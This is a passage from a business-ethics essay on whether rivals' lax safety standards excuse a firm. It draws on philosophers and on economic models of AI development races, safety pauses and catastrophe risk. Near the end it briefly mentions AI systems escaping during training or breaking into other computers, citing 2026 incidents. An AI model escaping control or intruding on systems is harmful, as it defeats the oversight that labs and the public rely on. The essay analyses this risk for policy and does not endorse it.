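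The same is true of the firm that earns 10 million a year and would lose 4 million a year if it adopted the measure alone. With 20 million in reserve, it could run a safe plant for five years. When it could no longer pay for the measure, it could end the danger by closing the plant. The firm therefore never has to run the plant without the measure. By Estlund's test it can comply, and its real objection is to the cost. That may be a serious objection, but the principle that people ought to do only what they can do doesn't support it.

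Some duties require the firm to survive. A chemical company that has to monitor an old waste site for thirty years can't do so after it has closed, so a new safety rule that bankrupts the company may create a danger at that site. A person inside a firm may also be unable to do what the firm can do. Suppose a chief executive orders a safety measure, and the board dismisses her and cancels the order. The directors had the power to make the firm comply, which she lacked. Her inability is a reason not to blame her, but it doesn't excuse the firm.

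### When the standard costs too much to meet alone

So the objection that strict standards could ruin a firm is about cost. Moriarty reports that another critic, Abraham Singer, finds much of what Heath requires too demanding in actual markets.

This objection fails as a criticism of the standard itself, because a standard should be judged by what happens when every firm meets it. A firm that earns 10 million would then pay 8 million and keep 2 million. That is unpleasant, but the firm could survive it, and would be ruined only if its rivals had lower standards.

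Some firms might fail even if the whole industry complied, for instance if they earned only 5 million to begin with. But every maker would face the same extra cost, so they could probably all raise their prices. If customers still wouldn't pay enough, this would suggest that the product had been cheap only because other people bore its risks. This wouldn't be proof, because buyers often value a product at more than its price. A regulator would have to weigh the loss of the product against the harm prevented.

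Even if the managers of the firm that earns 10 million agree that the standard is right for the industry, they still have to choose this year between a loss that will eventually close the firm and a plant that puts outsiders at unnecessary risk. Heath's view that competitive pressure may excuse a firm doesn't help them much, because an excuse affects how other people should judge the firm after the managers have decided.

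Even if the risk of ruin is a good reason to reject a safety measure, it applies only to measures the firm can't afford. Suppose a simpler version of the measure costs 2 million a year and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1.5%. It would prevent 5 million of expected harm, and a firm with 10 million in profit could pay for it even if it lost some sales, so the firm couldn't reject this version for fear of ruin. A firm that says it couldn't survive the cost of the full measure should also be able to show how much it would lose and how long its reserves would last. The 6 million of lost profit is a forecast of how customers and rivals would respond, and a firm that would rather not pay for safety has an interest in a high forecast.

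## Whether rivals' lower standards release a firm from its duty

A firm that earns 100 million a year can afford to adopt the safety measure alone. If its managers agree that the measure is right for the industry, their main remaining objection is that it is unfair for their firm to pay while its rivals don't.

### Business as a game

In the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968, Albert Carr defended business practices that break the rules of ordinary morality. According to Kirkpatrick (2002), in *A Critique of “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, he argued that the ethics of business are essentially those of a game, particularly poker. In a passage included in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, Carr remarks that nobody expects poker players to follow the principles they hear in church, and that a player may properly bluff a friend out of the winnings from a good hand. A lecture outline, *Albert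 Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, lists his factual claims as that typical business practices break ordinary moral rules, that many or most business people accept this, and that a firm that abstains suffers a serious disadvantage. His moral claim is that the practices are legitimate.

If Carr is right, the rivals haven't released the firm, because the standard never bound anyone. But poker players sit down knowing that the others will bluff, and they can bluff back. The same may be roughly true of two companies negotiating a contract. It isn't true of the people who live near a plant, who never joined the game and can't win it. Carr's argument might excuse a good deal of bluffing between firms, but it doesn't excuse exposing outsiders to a risk of accidents.

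### When "everyone's doing it" is a good reason

Green (1991), in *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?*, sets out five conditions for deciding when the fact that a practice is common justifies joining in, even if the practice is undesirable. One is that refraining would unavoidably harm the person who refrains, and going out of business counts as such harm. Green compares another to a limit that the philosopher Marcus Singer placed on physical violence when no life is at stake. Two more concern whether joining in would encourage others to follow the practice and whether refraining would discourage them. For these two, Green considers what would follow if the conduct became a public rule, openly available to anyone in the same position.

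Green's last condition covers cases where refraining would bring even worse harm on other people. He calls it the Judenrat condition, after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose members often argued that their cooperation prevented something worse. He accepts the argument's logic but notes that its factual claim usually proved tragically wrong. A firm makes a similar argument when it says that a more dangerous rival would take its business, and that argument also depends on whether the claim is true.

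The firm that earns 100 million meets these conditions poorly, because losing 14 million hurts but is far less serious than going out of business. The test of a public rule is even harder to pass, because if any firm could skip a safety measure once its competitors had, a few careless firms could free the whole industry from its duties.

In his reply, *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), Richard De George begins by observing that children often try this argument on their parents, without success. Green's conditions help explain why. A child who has to go to bed earlier than her friends suffers no great harm, and her friends' bedtimes don't change how much sleep she needs. Similarly, rivals' conduct doesn't change how much harm an accident at the firm's own plant would do.

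### Competition without an enforcer

Some harms cross borders, and no court has authority over every company that contributes to them. In *International Business, Morality, and the Common Good*, Velasquez (1992) takes from Hobbes the idea that people have no moral obligations where no authority can enforce them. He concludes that competing multinationals have no obligation to contribute to global goods, such as protecting the ozone layer and limiting the greenhouse effect, until an international agency can make them all contribute. He calls this conclusion deplorable and uses it to argue for setting up such an agency.

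Velasquez limits his argument to companies that don't deal with one another repeatedly and have no effective way to signal that they are reliable. Companies that deal repeatedly can retaliate against those that refuse to cooperate, and if companies can show that they are reliable, those willing to cooperate can find one another. Few industries seem to meet both conditions. The three firms meet in the same market every year, and an inspector can see whether a plant has the safety measure. Frontier developers also compete on one model after another, and outside evaluators can report on at least some of their safeguards. So even if Velasquez's argument is sound, it releases fewer firms from their duty than it first appears to.

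Velasquez's starting point is doubtful too. He acknowledges that scholars disagree about whether Hobbes denied all obligation in the state of nature, and on the reading given earlier, Hobbes's laws of nature still bind a person's intentions there. The lack of an enforcer may explain why companies won't contribute, but it doesn't by itself show that they have no duty to. Companies may also be partly responsible for that lack. According to *International Business and the Common Good*, a response to Velasquez, multinationals have increasingly escaped government control by playing governments off against one another. A company that does this can hardly use the lack of enforcement as an excuse.

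### Why a firm must obey some laws that its rivals break

Robert Hughes, in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, considers an industry in which some firms break the law. He imagines widget makers that compete only on price. Complying with a certain law costs more than any firm's profit margin. When a large producer starts breaking the law and cuts its price, the others must do the same, save money elsewhere or sell at a loss.

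The usual theories of why people should obey the law don't settle what an honest firm should do when its rivals cheat. On the theory of fair play, for example, someone who jumps a turnstile wrongs the passengers who pay. The theory works well when nearly everyone pays. But if many firms cheat, an honest one has to choose between treating others unfairly and being treated unfairly itself, and the theory doesn't establish which is worse.

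Hughes's own answer draws on Kant. Every business needs other people to respect its rights to its premises, equipment and money, and those rights exist largely because of law. Hughes adds a limited version of Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which forbids acting on a principle that one couldn't consistently endorse for others. Suppose a firm evades tax to avoid a disadvantage against rivals who evade it. Its principle is to break the laws about who owns what whenever obeying them would make it a victim of unfairness. Members of the public who adopted the same principle could shoplift from the firm to make up for the tax it hadn't paid. The firm can't endorse that, so it must pay its taxes even if doing so puts it out of business. Hughes makes an exception for people who would lose their only means of survival.

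Hughes doesn't extend this to every useful law. If one removal company ignores a one-hour parking limit to deliver faster, its competitors may do the same to protect their position. They need somewhere to park, but they don't need the fairest and most efficient parking system, so they can give it up without inconsistency. Safety rules are different because everyone needs to know what precautions to expect from other people, and the law has to specify them where ordinary morality is too vague. Hughes concludes that firms must obey safety regulations and accident law even when their rivals don't.

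This argument doesn't cover standards stricter than the law, but some of its reasoning still applies. The managers of the three firms also live near other companies' plants, so they can't endorse a principle that lets those companies skip worthwhile precautions whenever a competitor does. This reasoning works best when skipping the precaution is recognizably careless even without a law, as when spending 8 million prevents 15 million of harm to others. It works less well when experts disagree about whether a safeguard helps, because then there is no agreed level of care for the firm to fall short of.

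Hughes also separates a custom from a mere pattern of behaviour. In Italy in the 1970s, he reports, the tax authorities expected firms to understate their profits by 30 to 70 percent, and they replied to each tax return with a much larger bill, as an opening bid in a negotiation. The custom had replaced the written law. But a practice becomes a custom in this sense only when the community at large accepts it, and the approval of the firms that follow it isn't enough. So "this is normal in our industry" changes what a firm owes only if the people at risk also find the practice acceptable. (Negligence law has its own rules about industry custom.)

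### Fair shares and other people's slack

Philosophers have discussed the fairness complaint most thoroughly in connection with duties to help. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska use an example from Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and ten adults stand on the shore, each of whom could save all ten. If everyone helped, each adult would save one child, but nine adults walk away. On one view, the others' wrongdoing makes no difference, and the last adult must save all ten children, just as she would have to if a fallen tree had blocked the others' path.

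Liam Murphy disagrees. He thinks the duty to help falls on everyone who can help, as a group, and each person owes only a fair share of the work, even when others don't do theirs. David Miller reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. *Taking up the slack?* (Miller 2013) considers people who can avert a harm by acting together and can divide the work fairly. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain, Miller thinks that people who walk away, unlike obstacles such as fallen trees, remain responsible for what they failed to do, so it would be wrong to shift their share to those who stayed. Neither philosopher would simply let nine children drown, since Murphy allows that his principle may not apply to some emergencies, and Miller says the last adult still has a humanitarian obligation, though not a duty of justice.

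Kugelberg and Stemplowska object that Murphy has to fix each person's share at some moment, and any moment seems arbitrary if the adults arrive one by one. The shares also can't stay fixed, because if one quick swimmer saves all ten children, the other nine adults have nothing left to do. So what a person owes depends on what others have done, and it is hard to see why it should shrink when they do more but never grow when they do less. If five adults leave, the natural answer is that each of the remaining five has to save two children. Bajaj (2019), in *The weight of fairness*, notes that in many cases refusing to take up the slack would show callous disregard for people in dire need.

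In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) accepts that doing more than one's share is unfair but blames the people who shirk. They wrong both the child they fail to save and the swimmer who has to save that child in their place. Finley is inclined to agree with Anja Karnein that this unfairness doesn't reduce what the swimmer owes the children. Instead, it counts against the shirkers, for example in working out what compensation they owe her.

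Finley gives a real example from the Mediterranean. After hundreds of migrants died in a shipwreck near Lampedusa in 2013, Italy's navy ran a search and rescue programme credited with saving about 200,000 people in a year. Italy thought it unfair to bear the cost alone and appealed to the rest of the European Union. Its complaint was against the other states, and the migrants had done nothing to weaken their claim to rescue.

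Blame is harder to assign when several parties shirk together. In another of Finley's examples, six children are drowning and three swimmers should each save two, though each could save three. Smith and Jones do nothing, and the third swimmer saves three children. Jones argues that he added nothing to her burden, because if he had helped and Smith hadn't, she would still have had to save three. Smith can say the same. Finley answers with Alvin Goldman's account of voting, on which everyone who votes for the winning candidate contributes to the victory, even though no single vote decides it. Smith and Jones both contribute to the extra burden in the same way. If a careful firm loses customers to two rivals, each rival might likewise claim that the other would have taken them all anyway, but this would be no more convincing than Jones's argument.

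### Harming people and contributing to a shared good

Most of this debate concerns taking up rivals' slack, which a safety standard doesn't require. To do that, the firm would have to pay for the measure at all three plants, at a cost of 24 million. A firm that adopts the standard alone pays 8 million for its own plant and loses 6 million in profit that it would keep if everyone complied. If the measure were a form of help, Murphy's view would limit the firm's total cost to the 8 million it would bear under full compliance. The firm might then owe a lesser safeguard that cost 5 million to install and 3 million in lost business.

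But Murphy doesn't apply his theory to duties not to harm. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain that on his account the duty to help belongs to a group, while each person has her own duty not to harm anyone. This suggests that a firm must meet any standard that prevents it from imposing serious risks on outsiders, whatever its rivals do. The rivals' conduct may matter, though, if a standard requires the firm to contribute to something that all the firms share.

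When outsiders bear the cost of accidents, the safety measure is a way for the firm to avoid harming them. A plant poses the same danger to its neighbours whether or not rival firms are careful. The firm can fairly complain about the 6 million in profit it loses, but only to its rivals, who gained the money. The neighbours gain only relief from a danger the firm created.

In the second version of the example, by contrast, the firms share the cost of every accident. A firm that adopts stricter standards alone ends up 3 million worse off, while its two rivals gain 10 million between them and give nothing back. The rivals can't reasonably demand that the firm do this. Since nobody outside the industry bears any of the harm, the firm seems free to hold out until another firm is willing to adopt.

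The answer changes if one rival has already adopted the measure. The firm then gains 5 million from that rival's effort, while the rival loses 3 million. If the firm adopts too, its gain falls to 2 million, but the rival also gains 2 million. The third firm would gain 10 million without contributing. That is unfair to both adopters, but it is a poor reason to leave the willing rival with a loss when the firm could cooperate and still gain. A firm is therefore released only from its duty to rivals who don't contribute, and it may still owe something to those who do.

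If none of the three firms adopts the stricter standards, each can claim that the other two's conduct releases it. None then appears to have done anything wrong, though each has missed out on the 7 million it would have gained if all had adopted. David Estlund suggests that several parties can together violate a requirement that applies to them as a group, even if none of them violates a requirement of its own. On this view, the three firms fail as a group. That seems right, but it leaves open what each firm should do next.

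### When acting alone achieves nothing

In some cases a lone contribution doesn't even help the others. *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003), by the philosopher Baylor Johnson, discusses shared resources that everyone has an incentive to overuse, such as a common pasture. Johnson argues that people have no duty to cut their own use to a sustainable level while others keep overusing the resource, because one person's restraint won't save it. He thinks their duty is to work for an agreement that limits everyone, and to keep to it once it exists.

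Marion Hourdequin replies in *Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations* (2010) that integrity requires someone who urges collective limits on emissions to show the same concern in her own conduct. Hourdequin also thinks Johnson treats people as too isolated, since their choices influence those around them. The argument from integrity is harder to apply to a company, which may have no single conscience. The argument from influence applies more easily, but it depends on whether rivals respond.

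Johnson's view fits the case of the stolen design, where a firm can't protect anyone by locking up its own copy and does better to work toward an agreement. It fits the safety measure less well, even in the version where the firms share the losses, because a single adopter still prevents 15 million of harm, although most of the benefit goes to its rivals. That adopter can object that the arrangement is unfair, whereas the firm with the stolen design can object that its money would be wasted.

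### Cases that don't fit the line

The distinction between harming and contributing is clearest when one plant creates a serious danger. Suppose instead that a thousand plants each release a trace of a chemical, and that each plant raises the yearly chance of illness for each of 10 million people by 1 in 100 million. No resident can reasonably complain about a risk that small from a single plant. Yet together the plants cause about 100 illnesses a year, an average of one per plant every ten years.

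One could treat each plant's emissions as a small harm to many people. The duty to stop would then not depend on the other plants, because stopping would prevent one illness every ten years whatever they did. That seems the better view here, provided the expense of stopping isn't far out of proportion to the illness it prevents. But some pollution does damage only above a threshold. If a river can absorb 100 tonnes of waste a year and other firms already put in 500, a firm that withholds its own 5 tonnes may prevent no damage. The philosopher Kurt Baier, in a passage that Green quotes, concludes that where the bad consequences are unavoidable, "there is no reason why I should make a sacrifice". A firm would need good evidence about the river before relying on this argument, since in many rivers each extra tonne does some damage.

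Goldman's account of voting suggests that the firm still contributes to the damage, so it could owe part of the cost of a clean-up even if withholding its 5 tonnes this year would do no good. The law may also affect how a case is classified. Hughes thinks that laws against air pollution give the public a right to air free of certain contaminants, but he admits that distinguishing substantial violations of that right from minor ones is a delicate matter.

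Safeguards against misuse are difficult for a different reason, because another person does the harm. Suppose a company sells laboratory equipment that a criminal could use to make a poison. Screening customers might count as helping the public, since the company doesn't poison anyone, but the company also supplies the means and profits from the sale. If it is the only supplier, selling without screening gives the criminal an ability he wouldn't otherwise have, which is close to imposing a risk. If ten competitors sell the same equipment to anyone who asks, screening by one company protects people only as part of a common effort, much like locking up one copy of the design.

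Adding the same filter to an AI model can therefore be a different kind of duty for different developers. If a developer's model gives much more help with cyberattacks than any other, the developer creates the danger by releasing it without the filter. If the model can do only what several unprotected models already do, adding the filter is closer to a contribution. Even then, the developer must not knowingly serve an attacker. It is wrong for a shopkeeper to sell a knife to a man who has just said he will stab his neighbour, however many other shops sell knives.

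Rivals' conduct can also change which action is safe. Suppose a shipping company thinks the whole industry should move its distress calls to a clearer radio channel. If it switches before anyone else listens to that channel, nobody will hear its ships when they are in trouble. The company's duty to keep its crews safe is as strong as before, so it should stay on the old channel for now. A standard that looks stricter on paper may therefore be one that a careful firm should not adopt alone.

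### What a released firm still owes

A firm that has been released from a standard must still be candid about it. It may not claim to follow the standard, or call its plants "industry-leading" in the hope that people will assume it does. It should also say which risk it has left in place, so that people can move away, buy insurance or press for a law. Candour also keeps the firm honest about its excuse, because outsiders often need the firm's own information to check whether rivals don't comply or a lone safeguard would achieve nothing.

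The firm must still meet von Kriegstein's requirement to seek a common standard and, failing that, turn to the government. This fits John Rawls's view that everyone has a natural duty "to further just arrangements not yet established". In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, Valentini reports that many philosophers use this duty to work out what individuals owe when institutions are unjust or missing, and she argues that this strategy fails. But the requirement doesn't have to rest on Rawls's view, because a firm that blames its rivals for its own inaction can't use that excuse to oppose a law that binds them too.

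Some people would call it hypocritical for a firm to demand a law that forces others to do what it doesn't do itself. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a similar problem, in which states that turn refugees away use an international organisation to force other states to admit them. Those other states have a duty to the refugees, but it is doubtful whether states that shirk the same duty may force them to fulfil it. A firm avoids most of this difficulty if the law it supports would bind it on the same terms as its rivals, but not if it asks for an exemption for its existing plants.

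A firm released from its duty still has to be ready to comply when its reason for not complying disappears. It should know what the measure would cost, have a plan for installing it and decide in advance what evidence of its rivals' compliance it will accept. A firm that would need three years to get ready gives the others a reason to wait as well. If each of the three firms promises to adopt the measure once the other two have finished doing so, all three can keep their promises without any of them ever adopting it. They need to agree on a date, or one of them has to go first.

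## What happens when one firm holds back and its rivals do not

A firm that adopts a standard alone may lose customers to rivals with more dangerous plants. The number of customers who leave and the danger of those plants determine how much of the 15 million reduction in expected harm remains. Rivals might copy the stricter firm, but the estimates below first hold their standards fixed.

### Sales that go to more dangerous firms

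Displacement, *d*, is the share of the adopter's sales that passes to its rivals. Suppose that expected harm rises and falls in proportion to sales. The sales that the adopter keeps then cause 5(1 − *d*) million of harm a year. The sales it loses cause *rd* million, where *r* is the harm that would result if a rival made all of the adopter's sales. Before the firm adopted the measure, the same sales caused 20 million of harm, so adoption avoids

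20 − [5(1 − *d*) + *rd*] = 15 − (*r* − 5)*d*.

The table gives the harm avoided in millions a year. A negative figure means that total harm rises.

| Displacement | *r* = 10 | *r* = 20 | *r* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 20% | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| 40% | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| 60% | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −20 |

If the rivals are as careless as the adopter used to be, *r* is 20. A sale that moves to a rival then causes as much harm as it did before, so adoption can't increase total harm even if every customer leaves. But once *d* passes 7/15, or about 47%, the measure prevents less harm than its cost of 8 million. If the rivals are twice as dangerous, *r* is 40. The measure then prevents less harm than it costs once *d* passes 20%, and it increases total harm once *d* passes 15/35, or about 43%. If *r* is 12 or less, the measure repays its cost however many customers leave.

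To estimate *d*, a firm can look at where its customers went after a price rise, a late launch or a shortage. Customers who would do without the product don't count towards *d*, because no rival gets their business. To estimate *r*, the firm needs to know how much harm extra sales would cause at each rival, and then average those figures, weighted by the share of lost customers each rival would gain. If two thirds went to a rival whose figure was 20 million and one third to a rival whose figure was 80 million, *r* would be 40 million. A single reckless competitor can therefore raise *r* enough to change the answer. But if a plant's accident risk depends more on its design than on its output, extra sales add little harm and *r* is low.

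Displacement also depends on how much the firm earns. Suppose that profit falls in proportion to sales. A lone adopter that loses 6 million to its rivals then loses 6% of its sales if it earns 100 million a year, and 60% if it earns 10 million. The firm that earns 100 million still prevents 12.9 million of harm even with *r* at 40. The firm that earns 10 million prevents only 6 million if *r* is 20, and adds 6 million if *r* is 40. So the firm that can least afford the measure also has the best argument that adopting it alone would do little good.

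The total doesn't show who bears the risk. When *d* is 60% and *r* is 40, expected harm from the adopter's own plant falls from 20 million to 2 million, while expected harm from its rivals' plants rises by 24 million. The rivals are to blame for running dangerous plants, but the adopter can foresee this increase, and it would be odd to call the measure a safety improvement without mentioning the increase.

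### "If we don't, someone worse will"

In a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says the project will go ahead with or without him.

This defence differs from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, though people sometimes confuse the two. Glover answered the claim about small contributions with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice one bandit's effect, but everyone goes hungry, and each bandit has taken a whole bowlful. The story doesn't refute the scientist's defence, because if he refuses the job and someone equally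 able takes it, the total harm may stay the same.

In the formula's terms, the scientist claims that displacement is 100% and that his replacement would do as much harm as he would. A firm that says "someone worse will" claims that its rivals would do more harm, so it can make its case with a lower displacement, but it still needs to show how much lower. All three firms in the example can claim that their rivals would do more harm, but the most dangerous of them must be wrong.

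The argument works best against leaving the market. If one of the three firms closed its plant and 90% of its sales went to rivals twice as dangerous, expected harm would rise by 16 million a year. But a firm that adopts the safety measure keeps most of its customers, so its rivals' figures don't justify staying in business and being careless. A firm that defends its presence by saying that others would be worse has a special reason to be strict, because it would lose that defense if it lowered its standards to match its rivals'.

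### Whether tougher competition makes firms less careful

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, call this reasoning the "replacement logic". It has three premises: the supplier would like to behave ethically but would lose market share by doing so; it cares about the consequences of what it does; and its buyers gain when it behaves badly, as a dictator gains from an unscrupulous arms dealer. They accept the first two premises and allow for the third, but show that these don't imply the common conclusion that firms behave worse as competition gets fiercer.

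In one model, each supplier chooses a price and a level of ethical conduct. Buyers who dislike ethical conduct treat it like a price rise. Each supplier cares about its profit and also about the harm it does, which counts in proportion to how much it sells.

Suppose a safety feature adds 3 to the cost of making each unit and makes the product worth 1 less to buyers, but spares outsiders 10 of expected harm. The firm can add the feature and keep every customer by cutting its price by 1, at a total cost of 4 per unit. If it cares about outsiders half as much as about its own money, it values the avoided harm at 5 and adds the feature. More generally, the firm chooses the level of safety *a* that maximises α*W*(*a*) − *c*(*a*) − φ(*a*), where *W* is the benefit to outsiders per unit, α is the weight the firm gives them, *c* is the cost of production and φ is the loss to buyers. Demand doesn't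 appear in this expression, so the choice doesn't depend on how many rivals the firm has or how easily customers switch.

Dewatripont and Tirole attribute the result to two effects that cancel out. Fiercer competition makes a firm lose more customers when it behaves well, but it also lowers profit margins, so each lost customer matters less. The result also holds if firms compete by choosing how much to produce. In that case a firm's ethical conduct doesn't change its rivals' output, so they don't replace any of what it gives up.

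The result depends on prices being free to move. When regulators fix prices, as they do for taxis, notaries and some doctors, a careful supplier can't win customers back with a discount. More competition then makes suppliers less ethical if buyers like bad behaviour and more ethical if buyers dislike it. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) write that when prices are fixed and buyers reward rivals for cutting corners, a firm that cares about the total harm has more reason to take customers away from those rivals. But it can attract those customers only by cutting corners itself, so a sincere wish to reduce harm can lead it to copy the conduct it objects to.

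A firm also can't cut its prices if it has no profit to give up. If competition had already pushed the margin in the example down to 2 per unit, adding the feature would cost the firm 4 and leave it losing 2 on every sale. Dewatripont and Tirole find that under intense competition, the most ethical firms and non-profits imitate less ethical ones. Dewatripont and Tirole would rather protect the ethical suppliers from for-profit rivals than weaken competition in general.

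The model also assumes that the cost of behaving well rises in proportion to output, but for many safety measures it doesn't. The measure in the three-firm example costs 8 million whether the plant is busy or idle, and testing an AI model costs about the same for a thousand users as for a million. A firm that loses customers has to spread that cost over fewer sales. Dewatripont and Tirole extend their result to some but not all cases of this kind.

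A firm that blames competition for its low standards should therefore be able to say why it can't keep its customers with a lower price, or why its margin wouldn't cover the cost. If it can't, its standards are probably low because it cares little about outsiders. A firm that cared about them only 30% as much as about its own money would leave out the feature even without competitors.

### What a slower lab loses, and how much risk it removes

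In a race to develop a technology, a firm that holds back loses time and may lose its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of such a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits it as the first formal account of how competitors skimp on safety to reach superintelligence first. In the 2016 model, knowing too much about a rival's progress can increase the danger. Each competitor chooses once and can't react to the others, but some newer models let competitors adjust as they go.

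*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out the prospects of all three. If they avoid one, one lab wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning instead of 33%.

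Anthropic's delay was at least six weeks. Suppose three labs are level and a six-week delay in training makes one of them arrive exactly six weeks late. With Gan's figures, its odds against each rival fall by about 10%, and its chance of the prize falls from 33% to about 31%. These results depend on how much arriving early raises a lab's chance of the prize, which Gan didn't measure. He set it at the level that would make racing labs use half their computing power for research.

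When all three labs race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule limited capability research to the level that is best for the three labs together, each would spend only 0.06% of its computing power on it. The race would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%. The table shows what happens if only one lab slows down and the other two then choose their best response.

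| Research share of the slower lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, one lab acting alone achieves 27% to 30% of what a common rule would, but 18 percentage points is still a large cut in catastrophe risk for one company to make. Most of that cut doesn't depend on how the rivals respond. If they stayed at 50%, the risk would still fall to about 61%, because Gan assumes that each lab causes a third of the danger. The rivals slow down somewhat because each now has an even chance of the prize, so extra speed gains it slightly less relative to what it would lose in a catastrophe. With a smaller prize, rivals in the same model can speed up instead.

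The lab still loses more than it gains by slowing down. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the accumulated hazard by 0.25%, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab needs a cut of 8.3%. Counting only its own third of the hazard raises the threshold to 0.75%, and the contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5 percentage points.

Gan also tests a rule on how much computing power labs must use for safety research. In the baseline, every lab uses 5%. Raising this to 25% at every lab, without limiting their speed, would reduce the risk from 75.0% to 53.6%. The labs would undo part of the benefit by racing harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%. If they used the same 25% for safety and coordinated their pace, the risk would be 4.1%. These figures suggest that a lab shouldn't treat a larger safety team as a substitute for going more slowly, although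 they don't show what one lab could achieve by using more of its own computing power for safety.

The percentages describe a scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, coordination lowers the risk to 3.8%, so there is less to gain from coordinating. The model also leaves out benefits to customers and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes.

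### When a leader gains by pausing

In Gan's model, any lab can reduce the danger by slowing down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. Their model has two firms, which can change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* below 1. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

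A firm that is behind can't reduce the risk by slowing down, because the leader is creating it. In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing strategy", the follower races until it catches up, while the leader chooses the best time to stop and then waits for its rival or the safety threshold to reach it. If the two are level and not too far above the threshold, both pause until the threshold catches up, then advance with it. If they are too far above it, both race because waiting isn't worth it to them.

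Whether firms will follow this strategy depends on how dangerous racing is compared with what it earns. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises, and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed, so if both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in a single rate, the effective hazard, and there are three cases:

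- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms prefer a joint race to permanent joint pacing, and no agreement to pace will last.
- If it lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a time even against a rival that never does, so a race by both firms is no longer stable.

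In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead slows down until its rival draws level. If the rival then paces too, both are safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have received had it never slowed. A firm that cares only about profit would still not make the attempt, but one that gave even a little weight to outsiders might. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of society's losses.

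Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that hides its new models until release can race unseen and build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of hazard, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a firm can benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. A firm can do this by itself, but it protects the firm from a rival racing in secret only if the rival does the same.

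These results assume only two firms. If three are level and one pauses, the other two can keep advancing the frontier at the same speed, so the pause removes no risk. In Gan's model, the same pause removes most of a third of the hazard. Which assumption is better depends on the danger. If a developer's own systems might escape during training or break into other people's computers, every careless developer adds to the risk, and the 2026 incidents at several companies fit this description. If the main danger is the arrival of the first system powerful enough to cause a disaster, which firm is in front matters much more.

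The safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model also rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. A leader that used its pause for safety research and shared the results could do more good than the model allows for.

Roussel and colleagues consider a leader that pauses while its rival doesn't. They model two states that each either pause or race toward superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is bad enough, both pause. If the states are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race. In a third case, each would pause if it trusted the other. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway. The laggard fears catastrophe less and races, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake.

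A firm that pauses alone can lose its lead to the competitor least concerned about safety. The risk depends on the size of the lead. A developer that is three months ahead can pause for six weeks and stay in front, but one that is only a month ahead can't.

The result assumes that the only choices are to pause or to race, and that catastrophe is worse than defeat. The second assumption suits a state better than a company. A firm that cares only about its own money can't lose more than everything it has, so a catastrophe that kills millions is little worse for it than bankruptcy. The preprint hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

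An opinion piece in The New Indian Express places Amodei's essay on pacing in the Subversion case because Amodei expects China, the laggard, not to stop. The piece objects that his proposed limits on chip exports won't make China more afraid of catastrophe. But the gap between the players in the model includes computing power, so the limits could still affect who pauses.

### Releasing a product before it is ready

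A firm can also hold back by testing a finished product for longer. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms whose technology may be unsafe. Each firm can release its technology immediately, which reveals whether it is safe, or spend the first of two periods testing it privately. A firm that releases first gets a larger market share. If the technology proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for only part of the harm.

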